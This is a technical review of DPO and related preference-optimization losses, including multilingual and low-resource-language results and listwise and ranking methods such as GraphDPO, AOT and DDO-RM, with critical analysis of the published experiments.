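| Language | OpenAI Moderation: DPO | OpenAI Moderation: CAO | ToxicChat: DPO | ToxicChat: CAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.08 | +1.54 | −1.05 | −0.59 |
| French | −0.15 | −1.21 | −1.47 | −0.84 |
| Chinese | −5.31 | −0.62 | −7.85 | +0.90 |
| Japanese | −0.12 | +1.10 | +2.05 | +0.63 |
| Bengali | −0.05 | +0.95 | −1.17 | +0.63 |
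| Hindi | −1.16 | +1.28 | −1.21 | +0.13 |

DPO caused by far its largest losses in Chinese, a high-resource language and one of Qwen2.5's strongest. Excluding Chinese, DPO's average change is −0.1 on the first benchmark and −0.6 on the second. The results therefore provide little evidence about harm to low-resource languages. They fit the warning about high-resource languages better, but English and French changed much less than Chinese, and the comparison measures classification scores, not the model's internal representations.

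A third benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 harmful prompts. Judging by the F1 scores, the model caught 86 of them in Chinese before DPO and 81 afterwards. The number stayed the same in Bengali and rose by one in Hindi.

The paper reports no repeated runs, error bars or value of β. Changes of about one point in Bengali or Hindi could easily be noise. Chinese scores fell on all three benchmarks, but all three presumably tested the same trained model, so one unlucky training run could have caused all three drops.

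CAO avoided most of the fall in Chinese, so the added penalty may well help. Its gains in Bengali and Hindi were at most 1.3 points. On OpenAI Moderation, it widened the gap between English and Bengali from 6.3 points to 6.8, because English improved more.

### Swahili and Bengali compared with Chinese

The clearest evidence against DPO in low-resource languages comes from *Language Chain in Alignment* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). They had a GPT-5 model translate the prompts and responses of 3,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. For each language, they trained three models on 90% of the translated pairs together with the English originals. A GPT-5 judge then compared each model's answers to 805 translated AlpacaEval questions with those of an SFT model.

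The table gives length-corrected win rates for DPO and Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), which Lee and colleagues propose. A win rate below 50% means the judge preferred the SFT model.

| Language | DPO: Llama-2-7B | DPO: Llama-3-8B | DPO: Mistral-7B | CRPO: Llama-2-7B | CRPO: Llama-3-8B | CRPO: Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.8% | 60.2% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 62.5% | 62.8% |
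| Indonesian | 57.9% | 59.2% | 56.0% | 63.8% | 68.0% | 66.8% |
| Korean | 54.3% | 65.0% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 68.5% | 62.9% |
| Swahili | 38.6% | 46.2% | 28.0% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 50.8% |
| Bengali | 34.9% | 34.8% | 24.6% | 37.5% | 53.9% | 48.7% |

DPO beat the SFT model in all nine combinations with Chinese, Indonesian or Korean and lost to it in all six with Swahili or Bengali, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance.

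However, this comparison used a variant of DPO that Lee and colleagues call SFT+DPO. Their training details suggest that the loss gave the likelihood of the preferred responses a weight of 0.8 and DPO only 0.2. The poor results could therefore come partly from imitating translated answers.

The models' English answers mostly improved in the same runs. DPO's win rates in English were 51.7% to 58.1% when the target language was Swahili and 47.7% to 57.0% when it was Bengali. Each run used the same loss and settings for English and the target language, so something about Swahili and Bengali, or about the translations, must have contributed to the failure.

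CRPO ranks four responses to each target-language prompt. The good answer in the target language comes first, followed by the good English answer, the bad answer in the target language and the bad English answer. This gives six comparisons, and the ranking part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i\succ j} w_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)}\big),\qquad w_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log(1+d)}-\frac{1}{\log(2+d)}\right)$$

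Without the weight w, each term is an ordinary DPO loss. G is a value assigned to each response (9, 7, 5 and 4, from best to worst), and d is how many places apart the two responses currently rank by implicit reward. CRPO also includes the likelihood term.

Lee and colleagues chose these values so that matching the prompt's language would not matter more than quality, but the weights partly undo this. Once the four responses are in the right order, the comparison between the two good answers has a weight of 0.74 (with base-2 logarithms), while the comparison between the good and bad answers in the target language has a weight of only 0.52.

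CRPO beat DPO in all 15 combinations, but it lost to the SFT model in both low-resource languages with Llama-2 and in Bengali with Mistral. Ranking four responses does not always improve on DPO. PRO, an earlier ranking loss (unrelated to the method of that name described above), had length-corrected win rates in Swahili of 11.8% with Llama-3 and 5.1% with Mistral, well below DPO's.

Some of CRPO's advantage may come from answering in the right language, which the judge was told to take into account. In a test with Llama-3, Lee and colleagues ranked the bad target-language answer above the good English one. The Swahili win rate rose from 61.9% to 67.4%, but results in the other languages were about the same or slightly worse.

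They also examined Llama-3's log-likelihoods on held-out pairs. DPO widened the reward gap but left the likelihood of preferred responses close to the SFT model's, so likelihood displacement probably does not explain DPO's poor results here. CRPO raised that likelihood, but the increase is not in itself evidence of better answers.

### Safety training with 100 pairs per language

DPO did better in safety tests. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three instruction-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They had each model write refusals to 100 harmful English prompts and used these as the preferred responses. The dispreferred responses were unsafe answers from an existing dataset. They then used Google Translate to translate these pairs into the other six languages, for a total of 700 pairs.

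The paper proposes a method called MPO and measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. A lower rate is better.

| Model | Benchmark | Bengali: before | Bengali: DPO | Bengali: MPO | Swahili: before | Swahili: DPO | Swahili: MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
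| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-X | 40.1% | 8.8% | 7.1% | 48.6% | 18.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 20.3% | 23.8% | 16.5% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-X | 6.7% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | 73.0% | 69.8% | 53.7% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench-X | 57.6% | 51.8% | 30.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 85.0% |

DPO lowered the attack success rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, sometimes by a lot, but it often helped high-resource languages more. On MultiJail, the success rate against Llama fell from 20.3% to 3.2% in Chinese but hardly changed in Swahili.

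The evaluation counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, and Zhao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 often wrote answers in Swahili and Bengali that had nothing to do with the question. Its very high attack success rates in Swahili therefore do not show that it gave useful help with nearly every harmful request.

This training did not usually damage general ability in low-resource languages either. DPO raised MT-Bench scores in five of the six combinations of model and language. Llama's score in Bengali rose from 3.98 to 4.76 out of 10. On the knowledge test M-MMLU, each model's average over all languages fell by less than a point. (The paper's scores for individual languages on that test seem to be in the wrong columns, since they put Gemma-2 at 61.2% in English and 73.4% in Japanese after DPO.)

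MPO uses the gap g between the log probabilities per token of the safe and unsafe responses. Its main loss is

$$\big(\beta\,g_{\mathrm{target}}-g_{\mathrm{dominant}}\big)^2$$

The first gap comes from the policy in the target language. The second gap comes from the original model in its dominant language, which is English for Llama and Gemma and Chinese for Qwen, and it stays fixed throughout training. A second term keeps the hidden embeddings of dominant-language prompts close to their original values.

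Like IPO, MPO gives the gap a finite target. It still learns from pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, so its success shows that a pairwise loss can work well in Bengali and Swahili.

The benefit of matching English example by example is less clear. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried replacing each English gap with the average, 1.58. They describe the gains as limited, but this version had a lower average attack success rate on MultiJail than MPO (5.1% vs. 6.0%) and only a slightly lower MT-Bench average (5.17 vs. 5.25).

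A version of MPO with a KL constraint did much worse. Its average attack success rate was 42.1%, above the original model's 31.9%. This shows that restraining the policy more is not always better. It does not contradict the CAO result, because CAO adds its KL penalty to a different loss and computes it on different text.

### Gains in African and European languages

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found that DPO improved EuroLLM-9B in four low-resource languages: Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. They translated prompts from a set of 20,000, and the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt in the target language. A reward model trained on English preferences then scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average became the dispreferred one.

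On m-ArenaHard, a translated test of open-ended requests, the DPO model beat the original model in all four languages after a correction for length. It also did better against the original than models fine-tuned on translated answers or on the highest-scoring answers alone. DPO narrowed the model's deficit against the larger Gemma 3 12B in Galician and Maltese but not in Irish or Welsh. All four are European languages written in the Latin script, so the result may not carry over to Bengali.

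Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO resists translation noise because its loss depends on the gap between two answers, while SFT imitates a single answer, including its mistakes. In seven larger European languages, SFT on translated data lowered benchmark scores by up to 11.3 points, while DPO lowered them by at most 1.3. But the SFT data had translated answers and the DPO data did not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

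They also compared DPO on English data with DPO on data from translated prompts. The translated prompts gave better results in four of six languages (German, French, Italian and Dutch). The advantage was 4.3 points in Italian but under half a point in the other three, which is weak support for the argument.

Belay and colleagues used DPO to build tutors for English speakers learning ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred responses and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the dispreferred ones, producing about 3,000 pairs per language. The table shows average ChrF++ scores, which measure how much a response overlaps with a reference answer.

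| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 25.9 | 28.1 |
| SFT | 28.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.0 | 35.9 |

DPO raised the score in every language for both models, whether or not SFT came first, but the gains from DPO alone were small. Belay and colleagues explain that DPO adjusts preferences and does not teach new knowledge, so a model with a weak grasp of a language needs SFT first.

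This experiment is an easier test than the one by Lee and colleagues, for two reasons. The tutors explain the languages in English, so much of their output is in the models' strongest language. The reference answers also come from the same generated dataset as the training data, so a higher overlap score may partly reflect a closer match to that dataset's style.

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 23 languages, compared DPO with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. Both improved the multilingual model they started from, RLOO more than DPO. RLOO scores fresh samples, so this result is consistent with the general argument for using them. However, most of the 23 languages have plenty of text, so the results provide little evidence about languages like Swahili.

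### Tokenisation and the CAPO loss

Tokenisers often split text in low-resource languages into more tokens than the same text in English. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) argue in *CAPO* that this makes DPO's margins incomparable between languages, and they expect a Nepali pair to have a smaller margin than a similar English one. The difference could also go the other way, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens and more tokens can make it larger. Their experiments did not include Nepali.

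Their loss drops the reference policy and adds a ratio of log probabilities. Writing ℓ for the log probability of a response, it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)+\alpha\,\frac{\ell_w}{\ell_l}\Big)$$

Pokharel and colleagues intend the ratio to grow when the model favours the preferred response, but because log probabilities are negative, the ratio as written shrinks. With ℓ at −40 for the preferred response and −50 for the dispreferred one, the ratio is 0.8, and swapping the values raises it to 1.25.

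The added term can outweigh the rest of the loss for likely responses. In the experiments, α was 2 and β was 0.1. If ℓ is −10 for the preferred response and −12 for the dispreferred one, the input to σ is 1.87. Swapping the two values raises it to 2.2, so the loss is lower for the wrong ordering. This happens whenever both log probabilities are above about −20. The experiments may have had few such responses, or the code may differ from the formula.

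The comparison of CAPO with DPO used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 800 pairs of translations into German, Chinese, Arabic, Italian, Dutch, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. In each pair, a person's corrected translation was preferred to the machine's original. CAPO ranked the preferred translation higher more often than DPO did, by an average of 16%. This measure compares the policy's raw probabilities and ignores the reference policy, so it favours a loss that also ignores the reference policy.

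On MT-Bench, CAPO averaged 7.40 across English, German, Italian, Chinese, French, Spanish and Japanese, compared with 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the original model. These languages are all well-resourced, so the study provides evidence about multilingual training but little about low-resource languages.

### Dialects

The experiments above compare whole languages, and there is less evidence on dialects. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that the alignment methods of the time widened performance gaps between English dialects, although they improved performance in several other languages. In this study, alignment includes SFT as well as preference tuning, so DPO may not have caused the wider gaps. The models tested are also old now, so the results may not hold for current ones.

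### Rival causes

The quality of the training data matters. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on safety pairs from several sources and measured attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Source of the pairs | Loss | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Google Translate | DPO | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| The model's own samples, ranked with a translation model | DPO | 27.7% | 42.9% |
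| The model's own translations | DPO plus likelihood term | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| The model's own translations | MPO | 8.9% | 11.1% |

Training on the model's own translations with the DPO-based method made the model far less safe than before. MPO did well on the same data, so the loss matters too. The likelihood term is one possible cause, because it teaches the model to imitate poor translations. The DPO arm in the study by Lee and colleagues seems to have combined a similar term with translated answers. But CRPO also used that term and did better, so the term cannot explain the difference between those two methods.

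How developers combine languages within a pair can also change the result. In one test, Zhang and colleagues put the prompt in the language of the dispreferred response and took the preferred response from another language. EuroLLM-9B's scores fell in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points, but rose by 7.3 in Italian. When the prompt was in the preferred response's language, only the Italian score fell. ConsistentGuard's pairs also took the preferred output from a different language than the prompt. If its reasoning was in different languages too, this could have contributed to DPO's losses.

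Weak starting models are probably an important cause. Zhao and colleagues found that, before any safety training, Llama-3.1's log probabilities per token for safe and unsafe responses differed by 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Llama-2 scored 25.1% on a four-option knowledge test in Swahili after either DPO or CRPO, which is no better than guessing. Llama-3 scored 36.0% after DPO and was also the model that CRPO helped most in Swahili.

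The relationship is not perfect. Mistral scored 30.6% on the knowledge test after DPO, above Llama-2, but it had the lowest DPO win rate in Swahili. None of the studies varies a model's proficiency in a language while keeping everything else the same.

The choice of judge also makes the results less certain. Lee and colleagues scored answers to held-out prompts with an external reward model as well. Llama-3's Swahili answers scored higher on average after DPO (−0.21) than after SFT alone (−0.49), whereas the GPT-5 judge had favoured the SFT model on AlpacaEval. The judge's preference was slight, at 46.2% with a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the prompts were different. For Llama-2 and Mistral, both the reward model and the judge rated the Swahili answers worse after DPO. There are no reward scores for Bengali.

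Even in well-resourced languages, the choice of judge can change whether DPO appears to help. When Zhang and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after DPO, one judge gave the DPO version a win rate of 61.0% in Danish and another gave it 49.3%. None of the studies that found DPO to be worse in a low-resource language had native speakers compare the resulting answers.

The value of β cannot explain why the studies disagree, since Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used 0.1. The learning rate might matter more. Lee and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁶ for every model and language, while Zhao and colleagues tried no rate above 10⁻⁶. Zhang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ but trained only a small set of added weights. Too high a rate could do more damage in a language that was rare in the model's training data.

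A shortage of pairs is a weaker explanation. Lee and colleagues had 2,700 training pairs in Swahili and found that DPO did harm, while Belay and colleagues had 2,871 and found a small gain. Zhao and colleagues often improved safety with only 100 pairs per language. But with so few pairs, it is easier to teach a narrow behaviour such as refusal than to teach good answers to any question.

### Whether any study isolates the pairwise loss

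None of these studies is a direct test. Such a test would compare DPO with a method that also uses information from outside the preference pairs, starting both from the same model and the same set of responses. It would cover high- and low-resource languages and repeat each run several times.

The comparison of DPO with CAO is close to controlled, since both used the same data and their losses differ by one term. But it has no reported repeat runs, and its largest effect is in Chinese, which is not a low-resource language. CRPO compares responses across languages within a single prompt, which the DPO arm does not, so it changes the information in the loss as well as the weighting. RLOO differs from DPO in using a separate reward model and fresh samples.

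Zhao and colleagues also trained KTO, which does not rely on contrasts within pairs, on the same 700 pairs as DPO. If those contrasts were the main problem in low-resource languages, KTO should have done better than DPO in Bengali and Swahili. Its attack success rate was lower than DPO's in only 2 of 12 comparisons, equal in 1 and higher in 9. This result counts against blaming the pairwise form of the loss, but it does not weaken the broader objection that DPO ignores responses and prompts outside its data, because KTO also learns from a fixed set of responses.

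## Methods that use more than one pair at a time

Many preference datasets, including InstructGPT's and UltraFeedback, have more than two responses per prompt. Developers running standard DPO often keep one preferred and one dispreferred response and discard the rest. Several newer methods use more of the responses in the loss, or add scores from a reward model.

### Four ranked responses

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses to a prompt, with A best, then B, C and D. A developer could train on A and D as a single DPO pair, or apply the DPO loss to all six pairs. A *listwise* loss instead treats the ranking as one event. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the labeller picks A from all four responses, then B from the remaining three, then C over D. With implicit rewards in place of the true ones, the loss is

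$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_A}}{e^{\hat r_A}+e^{\hat r_B}+e^{\hat r_C}+e^{\hat r_D}}-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_B}}{e^{\hat r_B}+e^{\hat r_C}+e^{\hat r_D}}-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_C}}{e^{\hat r_C}+e^{\hat r_D}}$$

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels at every stage, and that with only two responses the loss is exactly the DPO loss.

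The table shows the first update, when every implicit reward is zero. A positive number means the loss pushes up the response's implicit reward.

| Training on | Loss at start | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, A over D | 0.69 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All six pairs, summed | 4.16 | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plackett–Luce ranking | 3.18 | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

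With one pair, the probabilities of B and C change only because the model uses the same weights for all four responses. The other two losses use the whole ranking but differ in how much they raise or lower each response's probability. Both need the probabilities of four responses instead of two, so they roughly double the training computation per prompt. DPO on all six pairs takes about as much computation as the listwise loss, so it is the natural baseline for comparison.

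The extra comparisons can settle some of what a single pair leaves open. In the earlier example with one comparison of A and B, Policy 1 and Policy 2 had the same DPO loss, although Policy 2 answered D 82% of the time. With the full ranking and β at 0.1, the Plackett–Luce loss is 3.18 for Policy 1 and 3.72 for Policy 2. (Policy 1 does no better than the reference policy, because it made B less likely and this ranking puts B above C and D.)

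The global information these losses supply is limited to the other listed responses to the same prompt. If all four responses become a tenth as likely, none of the three losses changes, and the lost probability can go to an unranked fifth response.

### Rankings against plain DPO

A longer list does not guarantee a better model. *LiPO* (2024) compared several losses on the same listwise data and found that the Plackett–Luce version of DPO did no better than the pairwise version. The paper attributes this to the Plackett–Luce loss enforcing an exact order regardless of how much the responses differ in quality. If B scores 7.1 and C scores 7.0, the loss is the same as it would be if C had scored 2.

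LiPO-λ, the method that did improve on DPO in that study, uses the responses' scores as well as their order. According to *Follow the Winners* (2026), it weights each pair by the pair's contribution to a ranking metric, so a mistake matters more if the two responses have very different scores. CRPO, the cross-lingual method in the previous section, uses weights of this kind.

In *PLOT*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran another test that favoured plain DPO. They trained three models on 4,000 examples from Anthropic's harmlessness data, to which earlier researchers had added ChatGPT responses, and measured how often six automated attacks produced harmful output. PRO is the Plackett–Luce ranking loss that did badly in Swahili, and AOT, described below, compares responses across a whole batch. The figures are averages over the six attacks, and lower is better.

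| Model | Before | DPO | PRO | AOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 15.4% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6% | 18.8% | 23.6% | 15.1% |

PRO did worse than DPO against every attack on every model. Zhu and colleagues ran all the baselines with their default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Listwise DPO with preference mixing

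Sun and colleagues replace the ranking with a target distribution. Their method, λ-DPO, takes several responses to each prompt, with scores on several criteria. It turns the implicit rewards into a distribution over the N listed responses,

$$P_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

and minimises −Σ p(y_i) log P_θ(y_i), where p is the target. Each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, has its own target distribution, and p is their average with weights λ.

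If the target for A, B, C and D is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the pushes at the start are +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. They fall to zero once the implicit rewards give that distribution, with A's reward exceeding D's by ln 4, or about 1.39. The target therefore also protects against the infinite margins that cause trouble in DPO. With two responses, the method is the same as DPO with soft labels.

Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics.

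| Model | DPO | SimPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.5% | 60.3% | 61.5% |

DPO was slightly ahead in two of the 24 comparisons, on MMLU with Llama 3 8B and on ARC with Qwen2 7B. Some of the largest gains were on WSC273, which has only 273 questions, so a single score has a standard error of between two and three points.

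Mixing the criteria explains little of the improvement. With all the weight on one criterion, the smallest Llama model still averaged 45.5% to 45.8%, so most of the 2.5-point gain over DPO remained. That leaves the additional responses and the soft targets as possible causes. A comparison with soft-label DPO on all pairs would help separate their effects, but the baselines were ordinary DPO and SimPO.

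Sun and colleagues say that changing the weights λ lets a user adjust the model's behaviour without retraining, but the policy in their loss does not receive λ as an input. Because the loss is linear in the target, training with randomly chosen weights has the same expected loss as training with their average. The result is one compromise policy, which cannot adjust to differences in people's values unless the developer also puts the weights in the prompt.

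### GraphDPO

Strict rankings are a poor fit when a program does the judging, since many responses get the same score. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, propose GraphDPO, which represents each response as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from it to every response with a lower score. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response i that beats at least one other contributes

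$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\,\text{worse than}\,i}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

and the loss is the average of these terms. For a strict ranking of four responses, this is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by three. The two differ when there are ties. If B and C tie, GraphDPO compares each of them only with D, and the pushes before averaging are +0.75 on A, +0.25 on both B and C, and −1.25 on D. The Plackett–Luce loss would have to order B and C arbitrarily and then push them apart.

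In one of their examples, two of eight programs pass every test, three pass 60% and three pass none. The graph has 21 arrows and leaves out the seven tied pairs. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) applies a similar approach to partial orders from several automatic checkers.

GraphDPO needs fresh samples, a program to score them and a forward pass for each sample. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the computation needed for the loss grows in proportion to the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. This saves little in practice, since they acknowledge that even the slower pairwise calculation is negligible compared with running the language model on up to nine responses.

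The experiments used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, trained with eight samples per prompt and tested on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). DPO used only the best and worst of the same eight samples.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
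| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

GraphDPO's lead is several times the variation between random seeds. DPO matched PRO on MATH-500, and its differences from PRO and LiPO on APPS were within the noise. Adding a verified solution as the top response raised GraphDPO's scores by another 0.3 to 1.5 points.

DPO and GraphDPO had the same number of generated samples, but DPO trained on two responses per prompt and GraphDPO on up to eight. Answers on GSM8K and MATH-500 are either right or wrong, so a prompt with three right and five wrong answers gives 15 ordinary preference pairs, which contain all the information in the graph. No baseline trains DPO on all such pairs, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of the graph loss from the benefit of more comparisons.

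A test with fewer samples suggests that ties matter. With two samples per prompt, the main losses of GraphDPO and PRO are both exactly the DPO loss whenever one answer is right and the other wrong, but GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO 86.7%. Apart from noise, the likely reason is that GraphDPO skips tied pairs while PRO trains on them in an arbitrary order. GraphDPO with two samples also scored higher than the DPO baseline with eight. With four samples, its score rose to 92.0%, and further samples added little.

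Settings could also affect the comparison. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for GSM8K, 0.002 for MATH-500 and 0.5 for APPS, and the best value for GraphDPO may not be the best for DPO. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) estimates that its best DPO configuration would beat its worst in 84.5% of comparisons, whereas DPO beat the SFT model it started from in 73.3%. Tuning can therefore make a larger difference than DPO training, and a new method can look better than DPO because its developers tuned it more carefully.

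The untrained model solved only 32.8% of MATH-500 problems, which is low for a model built for reasoning. Training limited responses to 2,000 tokens, so some of the gains on MATH-500 may have come from the models learning to finish within that limit.

GraphDPO also keeps some of DPO's weaknesses. Its loss approaches zero only as the reward gaps grow without limit, and Liu and colleagues reduce their KL penalty to zero over the course of training. When all the samples for a prompt tie, the graph has no arrows, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happened for 53% of the APPS test prompts they examined with the untrained model.

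### Alignment via Optimal Transport

The methods so far compare responses to a single prompt. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduces Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which compares distributions across a whole batch. AOT aims for preferred responses to have higher log-ratios than dispreferred ones at every quantile, so the lowest preferred value should exceed the lowest dispreferred value, the preferred median should exceed the dispreferred median, and so on. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

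AOT sorts the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses in a batch separately, then matches the two lists by rank. It applies a loss such as DPO's to the gap between each matched pair. The name refers to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, which for single numbers reduces to sorting.

Take a batch of two pairs with β at 0.1:

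| | Preferred log-ratio | Dispreferred log-ratio | DPO gap | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | +2 | +6 | −4 | 0.60 |
| Pair 2 | +12 | −4 | +16 | 0.17 |

DPO gives more weight to pair 1, which the policy orders wrongly. AOT matches +2 with −4 and +12 with +6, so both gaps are +6 and both weights are 0.35. The preferred responses already have the higher value at every quantile, even though the policy still orders pair 1 wrongly.

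This version of AOT can therefore use data in which good and bad responses come from different prompts, but it ignores pairings when they exist. It also departs from DPO's derivation, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only between responses to the same prompt. A second version keeps the pairs and computes, for each one, the log odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one. It then requires the policy's sorted values to exceed the reference policy's.

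Sorting adds almost no computation. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Melnyk and colleagues used the same data and a β of 0.01 for all methods, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The first row is the average of four runs.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | AOT, paired | AOT, unpaired |
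|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite 7B | 39.2% | 45.7% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| OpenHermes 7B | 17.9% | 15.5% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| Starling 7B | 28.6% | 28.6% | 30.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.1% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 28.4% | 32.8% | 34.3% |

AOT beat DPO with every model, though the paired version's lead on Llama 3 was only half a point. On six other benchmarks the methods were nearly tied. For Merlinite, DPO was slightly ahead of both versions of AOT on ARC and MMLU.

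The gain may not have come from distribution-level information. The unpaired version of AOT usually did better than the paired version, although it ignores which responses share a prompt. On Merlinite, the difference between paired AOT and IPO, which uses only individual pairs, was within the noise. But AOT's score rose with batch size, as expected if matching larger samples helps.

AOT also did better than DPO in all 18 comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, but sorting can hardly explain that result. They used a total batch of four examples, one on each of four processors. If each processor sorted only its own example, there was nothing to rearrange, and AOT with the logistic loss was the same as DPO apart from the value of β. The difference may come from the default settings.

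Zhu and colleagues' own method adds a term that pulls the model's next-token distribution towards tokens that are more frequent in preferred responses. On Llama 3.2 3B, adding it to DPO lowered the success rate of one attack from 8.5% to 4.4%. The comparison did not use equal data, because the token frequencies came from all 42,536 examples while DPO trained on 4,000. The term uses global information in a crude sense, since its target distribution is the same for every prompt.

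### DDO-RM

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, bring back the separate reward model. For each prompt, the method takes a set of candidate responses and converts the policy's average log probability per token, s, into a distribution p over the candidates. It then shifts p towards the candidates with higher reward-model scores r:

$$p_i\propto e^{s_i/\tau},\qquad q_i\propto p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau}$$

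Here η is a step size and τ is a temperature. Training fits the policy to the target q. The formula for q is the same as the one for the optimal RLHF policy, except that the current policy replaces the reference policy and a sum over the candidates replaces the intractable sum over all responses.

Suppose responses A, B, C and D start out equally likely and the reward model scores them 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. With η and τ both at 1, the target probabilities are 47%, 29%, 17% and 6%. If the reward model wrongly gives D a score of 3, D's target rises to 58%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method depends more on well-calibrated scores than a method that uses only the order of responses does.

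In principle, a reward model can score new responses and unlabelled prompts, so it could supply two kinds of global information that DPO lacks. The published experiment did not test this, because it used only the two labelled responses per prompt, which reduces the target to a soft label. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO, averaged over three random seeds.

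Both figures are close to chance. The test also ranks responses by their average log probability, which DDO-RM trains directly, whereas DPO trains the change from the reference policy. Nobody judged the models' written answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and say DPO is not an equal-information baseline because it has no reward model. They consider the fairest comparison to be PPO with the same reward model, or GRPO when there are several candidates.

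The case for GRPO is strong because it already does something similar. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Listwise Policy Optimization* that GRPO's basic update is a step towards a reward-weighted distribution over the sampled responses, provided the policy has not yet moved away from the one that generated them. They also prove that repeating an exact update of this kind over all possible responses concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring ones, as in iterative DPO when the latest policy becomes the reference policy every round. DDO-RM likewise rebuilds its target from the current policy and has no fixed reference policy in its loss. Many updates could therefore concentrate the policy on whichever candidate the reward model scores highest, even if that score is wrong.
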